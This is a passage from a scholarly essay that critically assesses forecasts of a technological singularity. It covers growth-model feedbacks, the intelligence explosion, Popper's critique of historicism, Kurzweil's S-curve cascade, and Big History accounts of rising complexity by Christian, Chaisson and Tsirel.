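If richer people no longer have more children, output could still feed back into ideas by funding research. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each stock rises from 2 units to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. By the same arithmetic, the generation after that would multiply output by 49.

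The economist Robert Solow, whose growth model is the textbook standard, joked about theories in which output would "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". He avoided the problem by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates, regardless of output. Roodman thinks this is implausible for technology, because rich societies spend more on research. The assumption is harder to dismiss for labour. Roodman's example assumes that more output leads to more workers, a link that broke when families became smaller, and he agrees that inputs growing at a fixed rate can prevent an explosion if they are important enough.

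Research has also become less productive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) divides the rate of progress in various fields by the number of researchers behind it. The density of computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but keeping that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years. Roodman answers that an explosion is possible even when ideas get harder to find, because a growing economy can pay for more research. In practice, expanding research has depended on hiring a larger share of the population, which cannot continue indefinitely.

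Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs that this limit was weakening. His key question is whether information and computing can substitute for ordinary inputs. If they can only complement human work, a shortage of people will limit growth, however cheap computing becomes. If they can replace it, capital should take a growing share of income and growth should accelerate. Nordhaus devised six tests, and *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* summarizes the first two. One is that productivity growth should be speeding up, but it was slowing. The other is that capital's share of income should be heading towards 100 per cent. He concluded that the tests together suggest a singularity is not near.

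Nordhaus's data predate the current generation of AI, so his results are weak evidence about the 2020s. His method is still useful, because national statistics offices publish productivity and income shares every year. A feedback between computing and output should appear in those figures long before any singularity.

### The intelligence explosion

The intelligence explosion is a claim about a narrower feedback, in which machines improve the design of machines. I. J. Good stated it informally, and the philosopher David Chalmers gave it a more careful structure in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that, unless something prevents it, people will build machines as intelligent as themselves, then more intelligent ones, which will lead to machines far beyond human intelligence. The later steps rest on Good's reasoning. The crucial premise is that the gains do not shrink along the way. If a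 machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent can only design a successor that is 5 per cent better, and the next gain is 2.5 per cent, the improvements add up to very little.

As Fisher and Severini note, Chalmers treats a "speed explosion" as a separate mechanism that can compound the first. The distinction affects whether there is an endpoint. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent better than the last and takes a year to design, progress is exponential. If faster machines also halve the design time, so that successive generations take a year, six months, three months and so on, infinitely many generations fit into two years. That requires the speed-up to continue without limit, but each generation may still need new chips, new factories or long experiments.

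The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), doubts that the gains can last. He uses the evidence of falling research productivity to argue that each improvement will be harder to find than the one before. He adds that a process with many stages can go no faster than its slowest stage, and that computing hardware faces limits of energy, heat and the size of atoms. He also notes that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains in performance, for example at chess. Anyone who predicts explosive growth in intelligence over many generations therefore needs strong evidence that none of these obstacles will slow it much.

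These are good reasons not to take the premise for granted, but falling research productivity does not refute it. Let A now be the quality of the machines and R the amount of research effort:

dA/dt = g R A^φ

With a fixed number of human researchers and φ below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. If machines do all the research, and better machines supply proportionally more of it, then R is proportional to A and

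dA/dt ∝ A^(1+φ)

Now any φ above zero gives hyperbolic growth, even though ideas are still getting harder to find. At zero, growth is exponential, and below zero its percentage rate declines.

The figures for research productivity allow a rough estimate of φ. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year while the number of researchers grew by about 7 per cent. For steady growth, the growth rate of researchers must be (1 − φ) times that of chip density, which makes φ about 0.8. In the economy as a whole, research effort must rise by about 5 per cent a year to keep productivity growing at one or two per cent, which puts φ well below zero. The same equation therefore gives an explosion with the chip figures and a slowdown with those for the whole economy.

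The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that machines do all the research. If people still have to do a tenth of the work and the rest cannot proceed without it, their speed soon limits overall progress, which is Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. Recent tests of AI systems on AI research can measure how close AI is to doing all of the work.

None of these quantities depends on the date of the first mammals or the fall of Rome. Even if a hyperbola fit the dates of events in cosmic history perfectly, that would not show that machines can do research, or that the returns to their research are large enough to sustain the feedback.

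## Popper's objection that a trend is not a law

Many writers on history have treated the patterns they found as laws without naming a cause for them. Karl Popper criticized this practice in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) and in a 1948 lecture, "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences". His chief target was Marxism, but his objections apply to any attempt to infer the future course of history from its past, including the convergence argument's use of a fitted curve as a forecast.

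### One history is a single case

A law of nature covers every case of a certain kind. In an example from Farnam Street, a ceramic cup will shatter if someone drops it from more than two feet, and anyone can test this by dropping another cup. But life on Earth has evolved only once, and the world has had only one history. Popper accepted that every event in such a process may obey the laws of mechanics, chemistry and heredity, but he argued that a description of the whole sequence is still a statement about one case. Someone who had watched only one caterpillar, however carefully, could not tell from this that it would turn into a butterfly.

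Korotayev's equation has this weakness because its 26 milestone rates all come from one history, like 26 measurements of one caterpillar. Korotayev and LePoire call such results "global macroevolutionary regularities", which is a fair name for a pattern in the record if the milestones are sound. But the pattern does not show that life on another planet would follow the same curve, or that life on Earth will keep following it.

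Popper knew that some historians would deny that history is a single case. Arnold Toynbee had compared more than twenty civilizations and found that they had similar life cycles. Popper objected that Toynbee counted only societies that fitted the cycle as civilizations, a problem much like the one with milestone lists. But some historical cases can usefully be compared, such as the separate regions in Kremer's study. Popper's objection that a trend is not a law is therefore weaker against claims about societies, because there have been many of them, than against claims about the world as a whole.

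Another reply is that other sciences also study unique processes. Astronomers can predict that the Sun will swell into a red giant in about five billion years because physicists have studied nuclear reactions in laboratories and astronomers have observed other stars at different stages of life. So a unique process can be predictable if its parts obey laws that people have tested elsewhere. The milestone curve has no such support. Korotayev and LePoire suggest that a slowdown after the endpoint might have implications for how fast other civilizations progress, but nobody has data on milestones from other planets.

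### Forgetting to ask when the conditions end

Popper's second objection is that a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. His example was population growth, which he said might persist for thousands of years and then change within a decade. Population growth began to slow in the 1960s, a few years after his book came out. Popper was making a logical point and had not forecast the slowdown.

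Popper thought trends could be useful and could be explained. Once researchers find the conditions behind a trend, they can predict that it will continue if those conditions do. The historicist predicts that it will continue without adding that condition. Popper called this a failure of imagination, because the historicist cannot "imagine a change in the conditions of change". His example was Marx's trend towards the accumulation of means of production, which he said one would hardly expect to continue in a rapidly shrinking population.

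Two of Kurzweil's best-known figures show how much can depend on the missing "if". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that the twenty-first century will bring "more like 20,000 years of progress" instead of 100. The historian Bess, in *Appendix L*, discusses the companion claim that all the achievements of the twentieth century would fit into 20 years at the pace of the year 2000. Both figures follow from the assumption that the pace of progress doubles every decade. If the pace in the 1990s is 1, then

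twentieth century = 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) ≈ 20 years

twenty-first century = 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

Three-quarters of the second total comes from the last two decades of the century. If the doubling stopped in 2030 and the pace then held steady, the century would contain 700 years of progress, which would still be remarkable but is about a thirtieth of what Kurzweil claims. The forecast therefore depends mostly on conditions in the 2080s and 2090s, and the twentieth-century record contains very little information about them.

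The objection applies equally to forecasts of a slowdown. Modis complains that Kurzweil and his followers neglect natural laws, but his own logistic curves also depend on whatever conditions set their ceilings, as his failed internet forecast showed. Korotayev's forecast of a long slowdown after the endpoint also needs a statement of the conditions it depends on.

Even defenders of a science of history accept this part of Popper's case. The Russian philosopher Rozov (1997), who wrote a point-by-point reply to Popper, endorses it fully and suggests treating it as a rule for how not to construct a theory of history. But he rejects Popper's view that scientific laws must apply everywhere and at all times, because researchers often use laws with a narrower range. Physicists, for example, accept that light spreads differently through crystals, liquids and gases, so its behaviour changes when ice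 melts. He argues that historians could likewise look for laws, rather than trends, that hold for one type of society, provided that they also explain how one type gives way to another. He cites the sociologist Randall Collins, who explained the long cycles of expansion and contraction of Chinese, European and Russian power by the repeated action of a few simple laws.

Popper and Rozov disagree less than they seem to, because a law for one period can usually be restated as a universal law with a condition. Kremer's feedback between people and technology holds wherever the food supply limits population size, and his model also explains what ends the feedback. Rozov wants this kind of law, and Popper could have accepted it too. But nobody has named a condition of this kind that held from the formation of the Milky Way to the invention of the internet, so Rozov's reply does not answer Popper's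 objection to a curve that covers the whole period.

### Whether anyone can predict future knowledge

Popper came to think that these objections had shown historicism to be a poor method without refuting it. In the preface to the 1957 book he offered a refutation. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* quotes his claim that "for strictly logical reasons" nobody can predict the future course of human history. The argument has five steps:

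1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore the main aim of historicism is misconceived, and historicism collapses.

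Singularity writers would accept the first step of Popper's argument more readily than most people, since they expect knowledge to transform everything. That step applies only to the human part of the record, because no one's knowledge affected the rise of the mammals. This limit barely weakens his argument, since the most recent milestones determine the endpoint.

Popper regarded the second step as the decisive one. The simple argument for it is that predicting a discovery in full means making it. A physicist who had worked out in 1890 exactly what Einstein would publish in 1905 would have discovered relativity in 1890. Popper also gave a more formal argument about a calculating machine that tries to predict its own future results. The machine would have to do the calculation that produces the result, so it could not predict the result before reaching it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia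 of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he concluded that no predictor, "human or otherwise", can foresee its own future results, and neither can a whole society.

This argument works well against anyone who claims to know what future scientists will discover, but less well against someone who predicts only how fast they will discover things. In the 1970s nobody could have described the methods chip makers would use thirty years later, yet a forecast that chip density would keep doubling about every two years would have been right. The second step is about the growth of knowledge, but the reasoning behind it covers only the content of that knowledge. Popper's argument therefore does not strictly refute the convergence argument, because a milestone rate is only the number of discoveries per year, whatever those discoveries are.

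Popper's earlier objection still applies to a forecast of the rate, however, because it too extrapolates a trend. Chip density, for example, kept its pace only because the industry employed many times more researchers. The rate is also little help in predicting a particular discovery. An intelligence explosion requires machines that can do research without people, and a steady flow of inventions in general is not evidence of when someone will work out how to build them.

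A prediction can also influence the event it predicts, which Popper called the "Oedipus effect". Chip makers treated the doubling as a target and planned their investments around it, so belief in the trend helped to sustain it. Fisher and Severini see something similar in AI, where the belief that the technology will transform society pressures companies and governments to get there first. Such a trend can last a long time, but it depends partly on people continuing to believe in it.

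As Popper himself said, the third step holds only so far as new knowledge affects the outcome. Demographers can put an upper limit on the number of people who will turn 70 by 2095, whatever anyone discovers in the meantime, because all of those people have already been born. Popper's objection is stronger against the Marxist forecast that capitalism must suffer worse and worse crises until socialism replaces it, since inventions can plainly affect economic crises. It is strongest against forecasts of a singularity, because they are about the growth of knowledge itself. It is just as strong against the certainty that no machine will ever surpass human intelligence, which is also a prediction about what future researchers will fail to find out.

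The last two steps claim too much. If the argument allows for rates, for conditional laws and for facts that new knowledge cannot change, it also allows for some theoretical study of history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1980 work by Hudelson, who argued that Popper had not shown laws of social development to be impossible or unknowable, and that Marx had not confused laws with trends in the way Popper supposed. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse asked more bluntly, in *Historical Laws* (1959), his review of Popper's book in *Partisan Review*, who had ever held the view that Popper was "so efficiently destroying".

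Popper's objection applies more to Kurzweil than to some other singularity writers. Horner complains in *Googling the Future* that Kurzweil writes "will" throughout, without even a cautionary "may". Kurzweil's *Reinventing Humanity* (2006) supports this complaint, with assurances that illness as we know it will be eradicated, hunger and poverty solved, and pollution eliminated. Korotayev and LePoire say that the trend may not continue, so the objection hardly applies to them.

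### Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves

Kurzweil uses his cascade of S-curves to answer the question of when the conditions behind a trend end. He argues that as one technology approaches its limits, engineers come under more pressure to find a replacement, which then improves beyond those limits. His main example is computing, where he counts five successive technologies since about 1900: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Computing power per dollar kept rising through all four changes.

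This is a much better argument than extending a line on a chart, because it is based on a specific process, with four repetitions as evidence. It also corrects critics' common mistake of treating the limits of one technology as the limits of the whole trend.

A little arithmetic shows what the cascade requires. Suppose each new technology multiplies the performance ceiling by r, and a new one takes over every T years. Over the long run, performance then grows each year by the factor

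r^(1/T)

If each technology is 100 times better than the last and a new one arrives every 20 years, performance grows by about 26 per cent a year. If the next one takes 40 years to arrive, growth drops to about 12 per cent a year. The same happens if it arrives on time but is only ten times better. Steady exponential growth therefore requires each new technology to arrive on schedule and bring an equally large improvement.

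With the cascade, the trend no longer depends on the potential of the integrated circuit, but it does depend on a supply of successors, and that supply is itself a trend. Popper had allowed for this when he wrote that the conditions behind a trend may sometimes be trends too. Pressure to find a successor can lead to more research, but it cannot guarantee that there is one to find. Successors did arrive in computing, which is Kurzweil's example. Air travel also had a cascade, from propellers to jets and then to the supersonic Concorde, but Concorde stopped flying in 2003 without a successor, and airliners now cruise at about the same speed as the jets of 1960.

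The scope of the defence depends on what engineers know about possible replacements. If several already work in laboratories, it is reasonable to expect the trend to continue beyond the present technology, perhaps for a few decades. But Kurzweil extends the same law back to the Big Bang and forward to a universe saturated with intelligence, and four changes of hardware in one industry cannot support that. Bess grants that exponential patterns can persist for a while in isolated areas, and Horner accuses Kurzweil of mistaking something that may be "temporary, local and limited" for a metaphysical principle.

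The cascade does not establish the curve's long-run shape either. *Fresh Look at the Global History* (Harper, 2020), a review of a collection edited by Korotayev and LePoire, describes a chapter in which Widdowson tries to reconcile Modis's data with Panov's. Widdowson also finds a series of S-curves, each leading to the next, but places the whole series inside one large S-curve, as Modis did. So a succession of technologies is compatible with either endless growth or an eventual ceiling, and the years before any ceiling would look much the same in both cases.

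### Prophecy and technological prediction

Popper did not object to prediction itself. He distinguished between two kinds, using a typhoon as his example. A forecaster may warn that a typhoon is coming, which people can prepare for but cannot prevent. Popper called this kind of prediction a prophecy. An engineer may say that a shelter has to be built in a certain way to withstand a typhoon. This is a technological prediction, which tells people what they can do to get a result they want. The Mises Institute phrases a technological prediction as "if you want A, do B" and a prophecy as "A will happen".

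Prophecies can be scientific, as predictions of eclipses are. Astronomers derive these predictions from laws and a description of the solar system's present state, but Popper argued that over long periods this method works only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The planets repeat their motions and almost nothing disturbs them, whereas a modern society is constantly changing and its members can act on the forecast.

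The Singularity makes this worse, because it is supposed to be the point at which the system changes most. If Vinge was right that "our models must be discarded" when it arrives, then no model based on earlier history can describe what follows. A forecaster could still predict that it will arrive without claiming to know what comes after. But anyone who describes life after the Singularity, as Kurzweil does in some detail, cannot consistently claim that it is a point beyond which prediction is impossible.

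*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places this kind of speculation in a "border zone" between technological prediction and prophecy, because writers regard the Singularity both as a product of human ingenuity and as a sign of the permanent limits of human reason. That seems right, and it suggests classifying each claim separately. "If machines could do all the research, and if further improvements did not become too hard to find, progress would accelerate" has the conditional form that Popper approved of. Engineers can investigate both conditions, and societies can decide whether to bring them about. The claim that human and machine intelligence will merge in the 2040s is a prophecy, even if its author also discusses engineering.

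Authors often move from one form to the other. Vinge opened his 1993 essay by announcing that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years" and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He then asked whether, if people could not avoid the change, events could be guided so that they might survive. Popper would have recognized the pattern from Marx, who wrote that a society that has discovered its own law of motion cannot skip the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". Both writers treat the main event as fixed and human choice as affecting only how painful it is.

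Vinge had gone further in 1983. By Fisher and Severini's account, he argued then that people could be more certain of the singularity than of the technical process that would produce it, which "cannot yet be predicted" but was also "not important". This reverses Popper's view of science, in which confidence about an outcome comes from knowing the process. Fisher and Severini contrast Vinge with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2009 made a similar outcome depend on current trends in technology continuing and superintelligence proving feasible. Bostrom thought both conditions likely. His forecast is still bold, but others can examine each condition separately.

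Some readers of Popper reject even conditional predictions about people. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani describes disagreeing with Brett Hall, another admirer of Popper, about economic reforms in Argentina. Masrani wanted to wait four years and compare the results with what people had expected. Hall denied that there can be expected results where people are involved. Popper's text supports Masrani, since Popper says explicitly that economists may test their theories by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. Horner's conclusion that technological forecasting is "essentially fraudulent" also goes well beyond Popper, who accepted forecasting as long as forecasters stated their conditions.

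### Snooks's charge against Kurzweil

In a 2020 chapter, "Is Singularity a Scientific Concept, or the Metaphysical Construct of Historicism?", the Australian economic historian Graeme Snooks accuses Kurzweil of unscientific historicism and then offers his own dynamic theory. The chapter appeared in the collection that Harper reviewed. According to Harper, Snooks objects that singularity writers have applied simple models to the wrong evidence, and argues that a detailed study of the record shows an exponential trend in history, not a hyperbolic one.

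Snooks (2002) had drawn the distinctions behind this charge much earlier, in *Uncovering the Laws of Global History*, which describes two mistaken kinds of historicism. "Metaphysical historicists", such as Plato, Hegel and Marx, imagined an ideal society at the beginning or end of history and treated everything else as movement away from it or towards it. "Positive historicists", such as Auguste Comte and John Stuart Mill, found trends or stages in the historical record and extended them into the future as if they were laws. Kurzweil fits both descriptions because he extends a trend and calls its endpoint humanity's destiny. Korotayev expects the trend to break, so neither description fits him very well.

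Snooks calls his own method "existential". It begins with "timescapes", long statistical pictures of output, population and prices, which he says must not be used as a basis for prediction. From these he builds a general model of how societies change, then works out the mechanisms behind particular periods, and finally models the institutions that go with them. In his model, societies change because people struggle to survive and prosper, using a succession of strategies. Western Europe, for example, relied on commerce until that strategy was exhausted, then gradually turned to technological change from the late eighteenth century.

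He avoids one of Popper's criticisms by looking for a mechanism behind the trend, as Popper asked. He also sets a demanding standard for laws. They must not be confined to a particular place or time, and they must support claims about what would have happened otherwise, for example if someone had suppressed the British Industrial Revolution. Claims about why societies rise and decline can draw on many cases.

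In other respects Snooks is open to the same charge as Kurzweil. He holds that a single process has governed human society for two million years and will do so for as long as society exists. He argues that without laws of history everything would be "a great cosmic lottery". Popper rejected both extremes. He agreed that historical events obey causal laws and denied only that a further law governs their overall course. Snooks also writes that if history has laws and people cannot recognize them, "we need to redo our history until we can", which leaves little chance of finding that there are none.

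Snooks also makes prophecies. In *Big History or Big Theory?*, Snooks (2005) gives "sensible and useful predictions about the future" as one of the reasons for wanting a general theory. In the 2002 article, he had already predicted a revolution in the social sciences as large as the one in the natural sciences over the past five centuries, and said it would rest on induction, the method he himself uses. Popper's second step rules out this kind of prediction because it concerns the future growth of knowledge, including its content.

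A further problem with Snooks's account of acceleration is that it also implies an endpoint. He proposed that each great transformation of life took about a third as long as the one before, a rule now known as the "Snooks–Panov algorithm", according to *As Big as it Gets*, an article about his work. Like Schmidhuber's halving intervals, these add up to a finite total, so the rule cannot extend past a certain date. Snooks can avoid this endpoint only by explaining what will stop the intervals from shrinking. That explanation would have to come from his theory of how societies change, since the sequence of intervals does not contain one.

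## Big History and the step from direction to purpose

Snooks sought a single theory of all human history. Big History covers much more than human history, and usually offers a story instead of a theory. Its best-known author is the historian David Christian, who argued for a subject of this scope in 1991. His story gives the convergence argument a reason to treat the formation of a galaxy and the invention of the internet as events of the same kind, which a fitted curve does not provide.

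### Thresholds and complexity

Christian identifies eight thresholds in the past. At each one, something more complex than before appears and lasts. In a review of Christian's book *Origin Story*, Zou (2022) explains that Christian hopes to give all people a history they can relate to.

| Threshold | What appears | Years ago |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The universe | 13.8 billion |
| 2 | Stars | Over 13 billion |
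| 3 | Heavier chemical elements | Over 13 billion |
| 4 | The Sun and planets | 4.5 billion |
| 5 | Life | 3.8 billion |
| 6 | Humans who learn collectively | 200,000 |
| 7 | Agriculture | 11,000 |
| 8 | Modern industrial society | 250 |

These dates do not converge the way milestone lists do. Life appeared about 700 million years after the Earth formed, but humans took more than five times as long to follow. The next gap is more than ten thousand times shorter, and the one after that is shorter again by a factor of about twenty. Big History therefore gives the convergence argument a direction, but the endpoint has to come from a longer list of events.

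Complexity connects the thresholds into a series. *Mythopoetic imagination as a source of critique and reconstruction* (Patomäki, 2019) quotes a textbook by Christian and two co-authors that defines complex things as having many diverse parts, arranged so precisely that the whole gains new qualities. For example, a living cell can reproduce, although none of its molecules can do so alone.

This definition is reasonable, but it gives no way to compare a star with a city. Last's *Symbolic Orders and the Structure of Universal Internalization* notes that Big Historians have tried to measure complexity by either information or energy. The usual information measure is the length of the shortest text that fully describes a thing. By that measure, a page of random letters is more complex than a page of a novel, because no shorter text can fully describe it.

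### Energy flow per kilogram

The physicist Eric Chaisson proposes energy instead. His measure, energy rate density, is the energy that flows through a system each second, divided by the system's mass:

energy rate density = power / mass

*Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (Chaisson, 2014) applies it to all of civilization. About 7.2 billion people used 19 trillion watts, or roughly 2,600 watts each. Dividing that by a body mass of 50 kilograms gives about 50 watts per kilogram. The table converts his other figures to the same unit.

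| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Stars and galaxies | 0.000001 to 0.01 |
| Plants and animals | 0.1 to 10 |
| Hunter-gatherers | 4 |
| Early farmers | 10 |
| Industrial societies 200 years ago | 30 |
| World average, about 2014 | 50 |
| Developed countries, about 2014 | 200 |
| ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s | 6.4 |
| Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s | 32 |
| MacBook laptop | 28 |
| Commercial airliner | About 1,000 |
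| Military jet | About 10,000 |

The measure improves on a list of milestones because it has units and other researchers can check it. It also shows, surprisingly, that a human body uses about ten thousand times as much energy per second as the Sun does, per kilogram. Systems that appeared later in cosmic history tend to have higher values.

Chaisson's measure is much less useful for studying a singularity, because it hardly registers improvements in computing. The laptop scores slightly lower than the Cray-1, and the military jet scores over 300 times as high as the laptop. Yet Chaisson reports that the number of transistors on a chip grew more than a thousandfold between the Intel 8080 of the 1970s and the Pentium II of the 1990s. A computer of the same weight that did the same work on half the power would score half as high. Chaisson warns that he is measuring complexity and "not necessarily"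 intelligence, so an intelligence explosion could happen without showing up clearly in his data.

Another problem is that the figures for society include the energy that cars, factories and power stations use, but the arithmetic works only if this energy is divided by the mass of people's bodies alone. Adding just one tonne of machines and buildings per person would reduce the world average from about 50 watts per kilogram to 2.5, below the figure for hunter-gatherers. Counting only bodies treats a society differently from a star or an aircraft, where the whole mass counts, although someone could defend the choice because the aim is to compare people's energy use.

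Chaisson plots the human figures against years before the present, with logarithmic scales on both axes, and describes the straight line as exponential growth. A straight line on such a chart is a power law, and this one would reach infinity at the present day. But the underlying rise is gradual, with energy use per kilogram growing about fifteenfold from the australopithecines of three million years ago to the industrial societies of 200 years ago. Chaisson also finds that many systems follow S-curves, and that engines, aircraft and perhaps society as a whole already seem to be levelling off.

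### The singularity as a ninth threshold

The list of thresholds ends with modern society, but Last reports that some Big Historians have begun to speculate about a "Complexity Threshold 9", which could turn out well or badly depending on what people decide. Last credits the idea to Voros (2013) and Simon and colleagues (2015). This threshold need not be a technological singularity. Patomäki notes that Christian, for example, raises the possibility of a new world society that preserves modern life's best achievements.

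Korotayev and his co-author, the environmental scientist David LePoire, connect Big History more directly with the milestone curve. In their account, cosmic evolution has two "arms". Change slowed as the Big Bang led to galaxies, stars and planets, then sped up with life and civilization. The singularity lies at the end of the accelerating arm. Korotayev and LePoire suggest that both arms work by combining existing structures into new ones, but this resemblance is very general and doesn't explain why one arm slows while the other speeds up.

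*Big History and Singularity as Metaphors, Hypotheses and Forecast* (Tsirel, 2020, in Russian) quotes a letter in which Panov says that each transition on his list resolved a global crisis caused by the dominant form of life or society. Early microbes poisoned their surroundings with the oxygen they produced, and more complex cells, which already existed, became dominant. Hunters killed too much game, and farming, until then a ritual practice, became the main source of food. The previously dominant forms survived in lesser roles. By this reasoning, the next transition should resolve a crisis that industrial civilization has caused.

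Nazaretyan, from whom Panov took these criteria, makes the largest claim about the coming change, expecting a transition this century "comparable to the emergence of life". He describes three possible outcomes. Civilization and then life could disappear from the Earth. Development could stop at its present level, which he thinks would only postpone collapse. Or intelligence could spread beyond the planet and begin to shape the cosmos. He argues that the outcome depends on whether people's ability to restrain violence keeps up with the power of their technology, because societies that gain power faster than restraint tend to destroy themselves.

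That relationship is worth studying whatever happens to the milestone curve, but the curve does not support Nazaretyan's comparison with the origin of life. A rising milestone rate implies more frequent milestones, each no larger than the last, and the equation does not combine them into one enormous event. He appears to have read the infinite value at the endpoint as a measure of importance.

Chaisson thinks a technological singularity is "highly unlikely the pinnacle or culmination" of cosmic evolution. He compares it with the birth of language, the Cambrian explosion and the emergence of life, each of which could have looked like a singularity at the time. His figures for people and machines together rise faster than exponentially, but he finds no sign of a unique event in them.

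Even so, Chaisson goes from describing what has happened to suggesting what people ought to do. He asks whether society should halt the growth of machines and answers that, given the natural rise of energy rate density, it seems it should not. But the fact that something has risen is not a reason to want more of it. Deaths from road accidents also rose for much of the twentieth century, and that was not a reason for governments to let them keep rising.

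### Tsirel's objection to a single series

Tsirel, who worked at the Saint Petersburg Mining Institute, argued that geological change does not belong in the same series as biological and social change. Life and geology have always influenced each other, but without a steady direction. Microbes transformed the atmosphere once or twice, and no later change to it was as radical. Coal formed from living things in waves, and almost stopped forming over 30 million years ago. The Earth's long-term trends, such as the cooling of its core, slowed until they were hard to detect among cycles and random events. Geology also did not have to lead to life, since Venus and Mars are almost certainly lifeless today. Tsirel also excluded cosmic history, because it slows down and the Earth is far too small to represent the universe.

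This is a serious problem for Kurzweil's version of the milestone list, which begins with the Milky Way, but less so for Panov's, which begins with life. Tsirel accepts that biological and social evolution are connected and that both have sped up, though he thinks they did so in bursts, with long periods of stagnation.

He also checked the acceleration against a timescale in which geologists divide the last 541 million years into stages, mostly according to changes in fossils. If evolution had accelerated as smoothly as the milestone curve implies, these stages should have steadily become much shorter. Only the last five stages follow this pattern. Most earlier stages are roughly similar in length, though the older ones tend to be slightly longer. Tsirel does not insist that this timescale measures evolution better than the milestone lists, but the geologists who drew it up had no interest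 in a singularity.

Tsirel explains the smooth lists psychologically. People confidently judge two things to be of different orders of size only when one is at least 2.5 to 3 times as large as the other. Mining manuals, for example, recommend ranking blocks of the Earth's crust by steps of about three. Tsirel suspects that Panov and Diakonov unconsciously spaced their periods in the same way. He also doubts that every transition met Panov's criteria. For example, James Watt improved the steam engine when England was short of wood and its existing pumps were inefficient, but these problems did not amount to a crisis of world civilization.

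Tsirel then tested how far a hyperbola depends on the actual course of history. He compared estimates of world population with three invented histories, in which industrial growth began in ancient Rome, in Song dynasty China, or in Japan after a long delay. In these, population reached its actual 1800 level in AD 600, 1380 and 2150 respectively. With Kremer's data, a hyperbola fitted the real history with an R² of 0.982 and the invented ones with an R² of 0.982 to 0.987. A good fit therefore gives no reason to think that the Industrial Revolution had to happen when it did, since a hyperbola would have fitted about as well if the Industrial Revolution had come a thousand years earlier.

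Tsirel interprets the same sequence of events very differently. He compares human civilization to a tumour that the biosphere produced, because people have destroyed ecosystems and reversed the growth in the number of species. Artificial intelligence and changes to the human genome may do the same to society. Most Big Historians would call each of these steps a rise in complexity. Both accounts share the same dates and direction, so these can't establish whether the sequence is progress.

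### Big History as science and as origin story

Many Big Historians openly say they want to provide an origin story. According to Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *The Story of Big History* (2015), Christian uses the word "myth" approvingly and does not take it to mean something untrue. He thinks people need an account of where they came from and that science can now provide one.

Patomäki, who studies world politics, agrees that a story can be both myth and science. He thinks researchers can test its parts by checking whether the events happened in the stated order and whether the supposed mechanisms exist. The shape of the story is harder to test. A narrative needs an ending, but history goes on, so "this sense of ending must be artificially created". Several plausible stories may fit the same events. Tsirel and the singularity writers, for example, can agree about the past and still disagree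 because they choose different endings.

Patomäki finds two conflicting stories in Big History. One ends in death, as the Sun dies and the universe runs down. The other is about life and learning, and leaves the future open. Christian wants to encourage global cooperation, which fits the hopeful story, but his books also describe a future universe as a "galactic graveyard". Patomäki fears that this description could discourage such cooperation. He also objects that Big Historians assume science supports an enlightened world community, although scientists also design weapons and serve companies.

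He prefers the story of life and learning, and argues that history has a "rational tendential direction", since people can correct false beliefs, settle conflicts and build better institutions. He says none of this happens automatically. But his case for the hopeful story rests partly on its effects on readers, and a discouraging forecast, such as that the Sun will exhaust its fuel, can still be correct.

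The historian Ian Hesketh is more critical. In *A History of Big History* (2023), he compares the genre with earlier attempts to join human and natural history, including universal histories and the "evolutionary epic". According to his university's summary of the book, *A History of Big History* (University of Queensland, 2024), Big History "privileges necessity at the expense of contingency". In an essay quoted by the website (Roughly) Daily, Hesketh adds that it reduces human history to processes beyond human control, and so favours the natural over the political. Another passage, in Bunk's *What Big History Overlooks In Its Myth*, argues that people fit awkwardly into the scheme because they are products of nature who can also understand and change it.

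Big Historians can answer that they do not believe in necessity. Christian says that each threshold needed the right conditions, and Nazaretyan writes that every crisis could have ended differently. But a list of thresholds contains only the steps that led to the present, which makes the path look straighter than it was. It omits, for example, the industrial revolutions that Tsirel says began in antiquity and in Song China but broke off without a transition.

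The story is also a poor guide to what people should do next. In *Big History and Great Transition*, Sideris discusses Christian's hope that human creativity will keep solving new crises, as it always has. She asks how a story about humanity's rise to dominance can help people escape a crisis that this dominance seems to have caused. Creativity may well help, but the record of past thresholds can't show that it will be enough, because humans could compile that record only if they had survived.

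Georg Gangl, a more sympathetic reviewer of Hesketh's book whom the bookseller Akademika quotes, suggests that Big History could be a popular account of what the historical sciences have discovered, perhaps "true enough" for that purpose, rather than an ambitious research programme or a creation myth. This seems the fairest description of Christian's books. If so, they contain no evidence about the future beyond what astronomy, biology and history already provide.

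### Teilhard and Kurzweil on purpose

A claim about direction can turn into a claim about purpose in four steps:

- Complexity has increased.
- It will continue to increase.
- It had to increase.
- It increased in order to reach a particular end.

Chaisson's measurements are evidence for the first statement. They support the second only if the causes of the increase persist. The third requires a law, and the fourth requires something that could have had an aim. Chaisson himself does not go nearly that far. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014), he writes that complex systems evolve "unceasingly, uncaringly, and unpredictably".

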